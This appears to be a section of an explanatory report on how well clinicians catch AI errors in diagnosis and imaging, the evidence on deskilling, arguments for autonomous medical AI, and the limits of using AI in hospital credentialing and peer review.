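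That division fails if the conversation cannot change the plan. Suppose the patient is a pianist who would rather keep the feeling in her fingers than gain a few months of life. The person talking to her must know the alternatives well enough to respond and have the authority to change the treatment. Otherwise the hospital is announcing a decision rather than seeking her consent. The consent argument therefore supports having a qualified person with power over the plan talk with the patient. It does not show that this person must have produced the recommendation, and it has little bearing on technical steps that patients never discuss, such as measuring a tumour on a scan.

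### Error detection

The last argument is the one most people think of first, and it depends the most on evidence:

1. AI systems make mistakes that can harm patients.
2. Clinicians who review the output will catch some of those mistakes.
3. In doing so, they will introduce fewer mistakes than they remove.

Few people dispute the first premise. The other two are empirical claims, and a hospital needs to test them for the tool and setting it is considering.

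A hypothetical example shows why the third premise matters. If a system is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and the doctor corrects half of those errors, her review helps as long as she wrongly overturns fewer than five of the 90 correct outputs. If a better system is wrong in only two cases and she again corrects half, a single mistaken override among the 98 correct outputs cancels the benefit. As the AI improves, the doctor has to become much more selective about when to intervene.

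The ACP uses the error argument but also gives reasons to doubt it. Daneshvar and colleagues acknowledge that AI may sometimes outperform clinicians. They also report that experts over-rely on automated systems as readily as beginners do, and that training does little to reduce this. The 2026 paper adds a concern about deskilling, the loss of skill through disuse. According to epocrates, the ACP treats this as an ethical problem because patients are harmed when a system errs and the physician can no longer recognize the error.

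Requiring a doctor's approval would not restore a skill she has lost. The hospital would have to give her practice without the software. The World Medical Association recommends simulation refreshers and periodic skills maintenance for this purpose.

### The case for letting AI decide alone

Emanuel and Baker-Butler, writing with the technology executives Neal and Vinod Khosla, challenged the third premise in an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they predict that AI could be ready to work autonomously in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Their claim covers five cognitive tasks: gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. It does not cover surgery or other physical procedures.

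They argue first that AI already performs these tasks better than physicians do. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of 302 cases. In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

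Their other reason is that supervision can make a good system worse. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Adding a person reduced performance when AI alone was better than people alone, though the combination improved results when people were better. They attribute the drop partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and partly to deskilling.

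The argument is coherent, and a hospital cannot answer it by repeating that physicians are responsible. It is less clear how far the evidence supports it. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, as the essay acknowledges, and only some of the 106 experiments were medical. In another comparison that the essay cites, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, unlike in hospital practice. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians. The models in these studies are also out of date, so current systems may perform better than those tested.

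Better diagnosis does not guarantee healthier patients. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article by the physician Rajiva Gupta in the Hindustan Times, mentions a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

Both sides have something to gain. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. Physicians' associations represent the people whose work AI would take over.

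Wachter's main objection is that doctors do more than diagnose and choose treatments. He compares them to a doorman whose other services people notice only after an automatic door has replaced him. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. Diagnosis could therefore improve a great deal, but the figure is not evidence that autonomous AI would improve it.

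In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), Whyte responded by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Chest pain favours his argument because the patient needs an urgent physical examination. The argument would be harder to make about adjusting a stable patient's cholesterol medicine.

Some products already divide the work differently. Gupta's article describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets the targets and limits, and the system gives instructions within them. It can also withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. This arrangement would break a rule that a physician must review every output, but it addresses much of the concern behind the rule, because an identifiable clinician has set the limits and the patient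 has someone to ask about them. UpDoc probably would not fit the ACP's exception for low-risk decisions, because too much insulin can kill.

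## Do clinicians catch the errors that AI makes?

Researchers have tested this by showing clinicians wrong AI output and recording their decisions. The errors are planted by the researchers in some studies and made by a real system in others. Clinicians catch some of these errors and miss many. Requiring clinicians to review AI output therefore does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

Two measures show how well a doctor checks AI output: the share of AI errors she catches, meaning that her final decision is right, and the share of correct outputs she wrongly overturns. Both are needed because a doctor who accepts every output never wrongly overturns one, but also catches no errors. Most studies report average accuracy, which combines the two measures and can rise even when the AI leads some doctors to abandon correct answers.

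*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises human-factors research that divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A doctor makes the first kind of error by giving antibiotics because of a false sepsis alert, and the second by overlooking sepsis because no alert appeared.

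### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

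Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent in the group that received errors.

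The second group's average includes three cases in which ChatGPT's advice was sound. If those physicians did as well as the others on the sound cases, their leading diagnosis was right in about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors. So the errors did not mislead everyone. But some physicians may never have seen them, because only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

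Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include this comparison. Correct AI support helped them considerably, but incorrect recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The Pakistani trial also had errors in half of its cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors could do less harm overall but be harder to notice, because a reviewer who has seen a hundred good answers has less reason to doubt the next one.

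In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested physicians with an AI system's own errors. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that looks up textbooks and guidelines and cites the passages it used. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could keep or change their own.

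The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with CORA's help, but CORA alone would have scored 87.5 per cent. According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians finished with the right answer in only 31 of those. They finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions that CORA got right.

In 44 of the 61 errors that got past the physicians, the physician had also been wrong before seeing CORA's answer and stayed wrong afterwards. More careful checking might not have helped in these cases, because the physician did not know the answer. In the other 17, the physician had the right answer and abandoned it after seeing CORA's. Only these 17 are clear cases of over-reliance, out of 48 decisions in which the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong.

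That is a small number to base a rate on. The physicians also answered written questions without colleagues or reference books, and were expected to spend less than two minutes on each question. Everyone answered alone first and then with CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

### Wrong output on scans and slides

In the best-known experiment on radiologists, Dratsch and colleagues in 2023 asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

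Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The experiment shows that expertise helps but is not enough to prevent these errors. Its results are not an estimate of how often this happens in practice, because a real product would not be wrong in 12 cases out of 40 and the ratings had no consequences for any patient.

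Mistaken advice from a confident colleague might cause errors similar to those caused by mistaken AI advice. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate whichever label it carried.

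A later paper, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, reports a more encouraging result for experts. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that were not there. Inexperienced readers correctly called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings of these falsely marked scans without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false markings. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. The study had only nine readers, so a few unusually cautious experts could explain the difference from the mammography result.

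*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI for reading lung tissue slides in which the AI's errors were as rare as those of a good system. The same readers diagnosed slides with and without the AI. Its output was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 per cent. The reader's diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of the 120, but most of these matches don't show over-reliance, because in 81 of them the reader had also made a wrong diagnosis without AI. The output had turned a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one in only 12.

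Many of the same slides were evidently difficult for both the AI and the readers. This weakens the case for using a second opinion to catch errors, which works best when the two opinions fail on different cases. Readers gave a wrong diagnosis in 460 assisted readings in total. The AI output was correct in at least 340 of those, so readers ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

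The published results of three of these studies give both numbers that describe a reviewer. Here, a correct AI output counts as overturned whenever the final answer was wrong.

| Study | AI errors caught | Correct outputs overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, as Sánchez reports them (mammograms, planted errors) | 20% by inexperienced readers, 46% by very experienced ones | 20% by inexperienced readers, 18% by very experienced ones |
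| Chanda and colleagues (skin disease questions, CORA's own errors) | 34% | 10% |
| Lung pathology trial (the system's own errors) | At most 23% | At least 7% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differed in difficulty.

### Errors that no alert reveals

A reviewer who checks only what the system flags will never find what it missed. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and the researchers had filled the test set with errors.

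Sign-off rules deal poorly with missed findings. When a system wrongly reports a bleed on a brain scan, the radiologist has a specific finding to dispute. When it reports nothing, examining the scan from scratch takes much more work than approving the output, but the chart may look the same either way.

In a study that predates current AI, cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect electrocardiogram diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent of cases, patients received heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners that they did not need. These clinicians still caught a larger share of the computer's errors than clinicians did in the image experiments.

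### Good advice that clinicians reject

In 2024 the usual worry about physicians and chatbots was that physicians would rely on them too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases with either conventional resources alone or conventional resources plus GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

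The physicians mostly did not benefit from access to GPT-4, although it could have improved their answers. They may have asked it poor questions, settled on a diagnosis too early or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but Goh and colleagues did not test these explanations. People often cite the trial as evidence about human oversight. However, it did not separate the cases in which GPT-4 was right from those in which it was wrong, so it provides little evidence of how often reviewers catch AI's errors or reject its correct answers.

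Later trials found more benefit from AI assistance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about managing patients but took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

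### Do explanations help?

In a 2023 randomised study based on written cases, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explaining why an AI system reached its conclusion helps clinicians notice bad reasoning. Systematically biased AI recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. *AI Consilium* reports that adding visual explanations of what the model had relied on did not remove this effect.

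Later work has mostly supported that result and suggested a reason for it. Chanda and colleagues compared cases in which CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

The citations also helped in some cases. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 77 per cent of cases if a citation seemed to support it, compared with 34 per cent otherwise. A citation gives physicians a reason to believe the answer, but they could not reliably tell a passage that proved it from one that merely discussed the same disease. The comparison is observational, because the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. A question that is hard to judge might both make a weak citation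 look convincing and leave a physician less sure of her own answer.

Other formats have produced similar problems. Chanda and colleagues cite work in which heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the areas an image system relied on, made radiologists quicker to defer to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. *AI Consilium* mentions a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

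*Trusting the Tool* concludes from experiments on AI-assisted decisions that explanations are more useful if checking them is much easier than doing the task alone. A box around a suspected polyp meets this condition because the doctor can look inside the box. A fluent paragraph in favour of a rare diagnosis probably does not, because assessing the argument takes almost as much knowledge as making the diagnosis.

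### Loss of skill

Reviewers can also become worse at the task itself, which is the deskilling that the ACP warns about. Unlike automation bias, which occurs while the AI is in use, deskilling would also affect patients whom the doctor treats without AI.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

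Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried because they were busier. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent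 inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they hurried.

The results with AI switched on are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the second period, AI-assisted colonoscopies found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, because using it had already made the doctors in the comparison group worse at working without it. That is possible, but a change in the patients or the workload could also explain why the rate was lower both with and without AI. Advanced adenomas are of most concern, and the number found per colonoscopy was almost identical before and after.

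No study has repeated the Polish design and confirmed the decline. The closest follow-up is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

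Experienced endoscopists found such a polyp in 28.3 per cent of patients before using the software, 26.7 per cent while using it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Less experienced endoscopists improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate changed significantly from start to end. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

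The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once the software is gone. In that case, "loss of skill" would be the wrong name, because the doctors would still know how to find polyps but would pay less attention on days without the software. The Polish results are still more relevant to a hospital that uses AI on most days.

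A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced. But a letter about it, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that colonoscopies without the software found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could also explain the gap. Either way, a detection rate that counts small adenomas the same as large ones could stay high while doctors miss the growths that matter most.

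### What improves checking?

Asking clinicians to record their own reading before they see the AI's answer is a popular recommendation with some experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this practice, called "cognitive forcing", reduced over-reliance in studies of AI-assisted decisions. The medical evidence is thinner. Every physician in the CORA study recorded an answer first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether they would have given up more without this step. Recording answers first also lets the hospital see what the AI changed.

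A randomised trial similar to the Pakistani one provides stronger support for showing clinicians how reliable the AI's output is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. For all participants, three of its recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests, as well as a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

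The researchers tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial does not show which one helped. The traffic light probably did more than the accuracy figure, because a red light marked the specific answer to doubt. The light was based on the average of three other language models' assessments, so it was in effect a second AI check and would fail on any case that misled all the models. A general warning may do much less. In chest radiography, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed incorrect advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

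Hospitals can easily require training, but its effect is hard to evaluate. All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed 20 hours of training, which did not prevent errors. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced them. A proper test would randomly assign doctors to training or no training, then measure how often each group accepts bad AI advice and how often it rejects good advice. Both rates matter because a course on the dangers of AI could also make doctors too distrustful.

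Reducing the number of alerts is a sensible recommendation, but none of these trials tested it. People learn to ignore a system that often raises false alarms. Hundreds of US hospitals have used a warning score called the Epic Sepsis Model. According to Sánchez, an outside evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays found that about 88 per cent of the model's alerts were false. But the model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and raising the alert threshold would have made it miss more. A hospital using a score this inaccurate needs a better model before it adjusts the alerts.

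Individual clinicians see one patient at a time, so they have no way to know how often the score is wrong across a hospital. Even if they check carefully, someone has to collect that information and act on it.

More time should help clinicians catch errors, because checking takes work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that clinicians defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. The trial in which physicians with GPT-4 made better management decisions but took longer is consistent with this, though it does not separate the benefit of the advice from the benefit of the extra time. A hospital that buys AI to shorten appointments may not leave clinicians enough time for the thorough review it also expects.

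Several other proposals are only recommendations so far. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems warn users when they have found only weak evidence and indicate whether a source proves the answer or merely concerns the same topic. Sánchez proposes that hospitals monitor how often clinicians override AI and periodically test how well they perform without it. A low override rate could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking it, so the hospital would also have to review a sample of cases to find out which.

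## Why are credentialing and disciplinary decisions reserved for people, and what may AI do in them?

A doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis usually harms one patient, but a hospital that accepts a wrong assessment of a surgeon may endanger everyone she operates on until her next renewal, or end her career when she did nothing wrong. Guidance for hospitals therefore tends to let AI gather and organise information about a practitioner while people judge it. This division is hard to maintain because selecting or ranking the facts is already part of judging them.

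### The NAMSS toolkit

The National Association Medical Staff Services (NAMSS) represents the staff who process credentials files. Its 2026 toolkit on AI, available through NAMSS's *AI Resources*, includes a document on appropriate and prohibited uses. The toolkit's main rule is that AI never independently determines credentialing, privileging, peer review or discipline. AI therefore may not, by itself, approve an applicant, authorize a surgeon to perform a procedure, decide that a practitioner gave poor care or suspend anyone.

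The toolkit is professional guidance and binds a hospital only if the hospital adopts it. A hospital that does so will have to resolve a conflict between two of its parts. One bars AI from interpreting licence status, sanctions or Data Bank records. The other lists risk scoring, eligibility determination and privilege matching as uses of AI, and each of these can easily involve interpretation:

- **Risk scoring** estimates how likely a practitioner is to have a serious problem. The obvious inputs are licence actions, sanctions and malpractice reports, and the software must give each of them a weight.
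- **Eligibility determination** compares an applicant with the hospital's minimum requirements, such as an unrestricted licence. If a state board has ordered a doctor to take a course in record-keeping, someone must decide whether her licence still counts as unrestricted.
- **Privilege matching** compares a practitioner's training and experience with the criteria for a procedure. A criterion might require 50 operations "or equivalent experience", and software that accepts 40 has judged what is equivalent.

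A hospital could reconcile most of this by limiting the software to comparisons that need no judgement. The system could report that a licence expired on 3 May, but would refer the case of the doctor with the record-keeping course to a member of staff. Risk scoring does not fit this solution, because its purpose is to weigh different records against each other.

Software that determines eligibility can in practice make credentialing decisions, even when a hospital reserves all formal decisions for its committees. If the hospital returns ineligible applications without processing them, no committee sees the applications that the software screens out.

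The toolkit's wording on human control is also inconsistent. In one place, AI is "not solely used" to make a decision, while in another the decision is "made exclusively by" people. The first standard is weak because a committee could base its decision almost entirely on a risk score and still comply by looking briefly at a reference letter. Medicare's rule that privileges may never depend solely on a certificate is similarly limited, since a hospital can give the certificate great weight as long as it considers something else.

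The second standard prevents software from sharing in the decision but doesn't limit how much it may influence the people who decide. For example, committee members who vote to refuse every applicant the software scores above 80 have still made each decision themselves. Neither standard requires them to check the facts behind the score, so a hospital that wants this check must require it separately.

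### The hospital's duty to choose carefully

The governing body cannot pass its responsibility for appointments and the quality of care to a software vendor. Patients can also sue the hospital for negligent credentialing, arguing that it was careless in granting or renewing a practitioner's privileges and that this led to their injury. This claim is separate from one against the practitioner for poor treatment.

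The doctrine grew out of *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1965. An 18-year-old broke his leg playing college football, and the doctor on emergency duty put it in a cast. The patient's toes became swollen and dark, and he eventually lost the leg below the knee. The court upheld a verdict against the hospital itself. The jury could find that the hospital had failed either to provide enough nurses who could recognise the problem or to require a consultation with its surgical staff.

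*Darling* concerned the supervision of care, but courts in other states extended its reasoning to the choice of practitioners. In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held a hospital liable for appointing a surgeon without properly investigating his application. A few enquiries would have revealed that other hospitals had denied or restricted his privileges.

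The court in *Darling* also let the jury consider the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of what it should have done. By the same reasoning, if a hospital's AI policy bars software from interpreting sanctions and its credentials office lets software do so anyway, a patient's lawyer could use the policy as evidence that the hospital was careless.

Hooper Lundy's *California Courts Uphold Hospital Decision-Making in Peer Review and Credentialing Cases* describes *Karkera v. Redlands Community Hospital*, a June 2026 California appeal court decision that shows how a hospital can defend a credentialing decision. A patient was left paralysed on one side and blind in one eye after surgeons removed a tumour near her pituitary gland through her nose. Her representatives argued that the hospital should have verified the two neurosurgeons' experience with that specific operation.

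The hospital's expert testified that neurosurgeons learn the operation as a core procedure during accredited residency training and so need no separate proof of competence. The trial court excluded parts of the opposing experts' opinions for lack of a factual foundation and ruled for the hospital without a trial. The appeal court upheld that ruling, finding that the plaintiffs had shown neither substandard credentialing nor a link between the privileging decision and the injury. The decision is unpublished, so lawyers cannot cite it as precedent.

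The hospital in *Karkera* won because it could tie its decision to a standard the profession recognised. A hospital that had relied on a vendor's risk score would need an expert to explain why the score was a reasonable basis for granting privileges. That would be difficult if the vendor kept the method secret or had never tested the score against later patient harm. The hospital would also find it hard to claim it did not know about a malpractice payment that an AI summary left out, because the full Data Bank report would be in its own file.

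However, the duty is to take reasonable care, which does not require people to do every part of the work. If automatic licence checks become normal practice, a patient could argue that a hospital was negligent for not using them. Negligence law is therefore a good reason for a hospital to understand and verify its software's output, rather than to avoid software altogether.

### A fair process for the practitioner

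A practitioner who may lose her privileges needs to know what she is accused of in enough detail to dispute it. If the hospital tells her only that a model placed her in the highest risk group, she cannot cross-examine the model, and perhaps nobody at the hearing can tell her which facts produced the rating. The hospital would also risk losing its immunity under the 1986 Act, because that immunity depends partly on making a reasonable effort to obtain the facts.

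A very different record satisfied the appeal court in *O'Hanlan v. Dignity Health Sequoia Hospital*, another unpublished decision that Hooper Lundy describes. Several committees spent years reviewing a gynaecological cancer surgeon's cases and obtained an independent expert's opinion. They concluded that she was exceptionally skilled but repeatedly showed poor clinical judgement and would not accept feedback from peers. After 12 hearing sessions, a review panel upheld the hospital's decision to end her privileges. She claimed that the process was biased, but the court found it fair and the evidence substantial.

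The surgeon in *O'Hanlan* was found to have great technical skill but poor judgement. A model that predicted competence from complication rates might have detected a problem, but it could not have asked her about the patient whose ovaries she removed without consent, or observed how she responded to criticism.

Human committees can also refuse to act on a conclusion presented without its evidence. Nossaman's *When Governance and Peer Review Cross Paths* (2025) describes a dispute at a California hospital, where a board committee investigated a physician's workplace behaviour for six months. The board then urged the medical executive committee to suspend him immediately and gave it 30 minutes to review the findings. The executive committee declined, partly because it had no direct witness statements, and the board suspended him itself. The courts dismissed his lawsuit as premature because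 the hospital's peer review was still under way, so they never ruled on whether the suspension was justified.

People wrote those findings, but a committee given an AI summary would also have to decide whether to trust a conclusion without seeing the underlying testimony. In California, the law may also prevent software from acting as the reviewer, because software holds no licence. According to Lawyers in Lafayette's *Doctors Judging Doctors*, a court held in the case of Dr Jason Lin that licensed physicians or surgeons must conduct medical peer review, though that dispute involved a company's board of directors rather than an AI system.

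Human peer review can also be unfair. The American Association for Physician Leadership attributes inconsistent decisions about similar alleged wrongdoing to the lack of a standard process across the United States. Software could apply the same rule to every practitioner. That would be an improvement if the rule were sound, but a bad rule would lead to the same unfair decisions at every hospital that bought the software.

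In *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine*, Weiss and Richman ask whether intelligent tools will end peer review. They describe peer review as the culmination of a compact in which society lets physicians police their own profession because physicians commit to putting patients first. This compact explains why doctors expect to be judged by other doctors. But because it was justified by protecting patients, it does not show that peer judgement must continue unchanged if another method protects them better.

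### Bias, missing information and mistaken identity

A risk score would probably use warning signs that credentials committees already look for. HortySpringer (2025), a law firm that advises medical staffs, lists as warning signs investigations and restrictions by licensing boards, unexplained gaps in work history, several moves in a short period, terminations, and patterns of malpractice judgments or settlements that are unusual for the specialty. Each can have an innocent explanation. For example, a doctor with a two-year gap might have been caring for a dying parent rather than hiding a dismissal.

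A committee can ask a doctor why she has a gap in her work history. A score that subtracts points for every gap would penalise doctors who take time off to raise children, recover from illness or requalify after moving to the country. A doctor's malpractice claims also need to be compared with those of others in her specialty, because patients sue neurosurgeons more often than dermatologists, and a raw count would make an average neurosurgeon look dangerous.

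Old credentialing files may also contain answers to health questions that hospitals no longer consider appropriate. The AMA's *Advocacy Update other news* (2025) describes NAMSS's January 2024 revision of its initial credentialing standards as part of a movement to remove invasive health questions that stigmatise practitioners. A model trained on older files could learn to rate doctors lower for having sought treatment for depression, even if the current application form never asks about it.

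The outcome that a model learns to predict may also be biased. A model trained on records of who was disciplined will learn whom past committees chose to discipline, including any group they watched more closely. Federal rules on discriminatory decision tools probably would not help, because they cover tools that support patient care.

Some of the most useful information about an applicant never enters a database. Remaley (2026), a HortySpringer lawyer, says that a hospital may generally contact anyone with relevant information about an applicant's qualifications, including colleagues the applicant did not name as references. A former department chair might say by phone that a surgeon operates well but ignores calls from nurses at night, which a licence check or claims history would not show.

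Before anyone weighs a doctor's record, the software must match it to the right person. Two doctors called Maria Garcia may work in the same state, and a search by name could attach one doctor's sanction to the other. It could also miss an earlier sanction if a doctor has changed her surname. Matching on a licence number or another unique identifier prevents many of these mistakes, but a staff member should still open the original record before anyone acts on a match.

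Language models add the risk of invented records. A speaker profile on Path LMS, an online course platform, describes research on using language models to help state medical boards process complaints from the public, and lists hallucinations (fabricated and incorrect answers) among the risks. An invented detail in a complaint summary could lead a board to investigate a doctor.

### How often would a risk flag be right?

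Serious problems are uncommon among practitioners, so even accurate software can be wrong about most of the practitioners it flags. To use invented figures, suppose a hospital has 1,000 practitioners, of whom 20 have a serious problem. It buys software that flags 90 per cent of practitioners who have a serious problem (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity).

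| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The software flags 18 of the 20 practitioners who have a serious problem, but it also flags 49 who don't. A committee that treated every flag as a finding would be wrong about 49 of the 67 practitioners it acted against, or about 73 per cent.

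A flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a practitioner has a serious problem from 2 per cent to 27 per cent. If reviewers could examine only 67 files closely, choosing the flagged ones would cover 18 of the 20 problems, while choosing at random would cover one or two. This supports using the software to decide which files to read first, provided that reviewers can clear a practitioner after reading the file.

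If the committee approves the 933 unflagged files with less scrutiny than before, it may also miss two practitioners whom a normal review would have caught.

Specificity has a large effect on the result. If it rose to 99 per cent, the software would wrongly flag about ten practitioners instead of 49, and about 64 per cent of flags would be right. The hospital therefore needs to know the software's specificity for its own practitioners. That figure is hard to obtain because someone must first establish who really has a serious problem, usually through peer review. In the American Board of Medical Specialties' *AI May Enhance Clinical Skills, Competence*, the researcher Dias points out that peer review is itself difficult to validate, and says that early studies of machine learning for assessing competence tested only whether the technology was feasible.

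A vendor could report 90 per cent sensitivity after comparing its software's scores with past disciplinary actions. That would mean the software flagged 90 per cent of the practitioners whom earlier committees disciplined, but those committees may have missed some dangerous practitioners and treated others unfairly.

### What automation offers

Automation is easiest to justify for routine checks that need little judgement. A hospital that checks licences only when practitioners apply and at renewal every two years could miss a suspension for many months. Without advanced AI, software can check the licensing board's records every night and alert the credentials office to changes, and the Data Bank's subscription service can notify hospitals of new reports.

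Casale (2025), another HortySpringer lawyer, answered a question from a hospital that had discovered one of its practical nurses was excluded from all federal health programmes. He told the hospital to remove her from contact with patients covered by those programmes and to find out why nobody had checked the federal exclusion list before hiring her. An automatic check would probably have found the exclusion before she started work, but a person would still have had to confirm that the entry referred to her.

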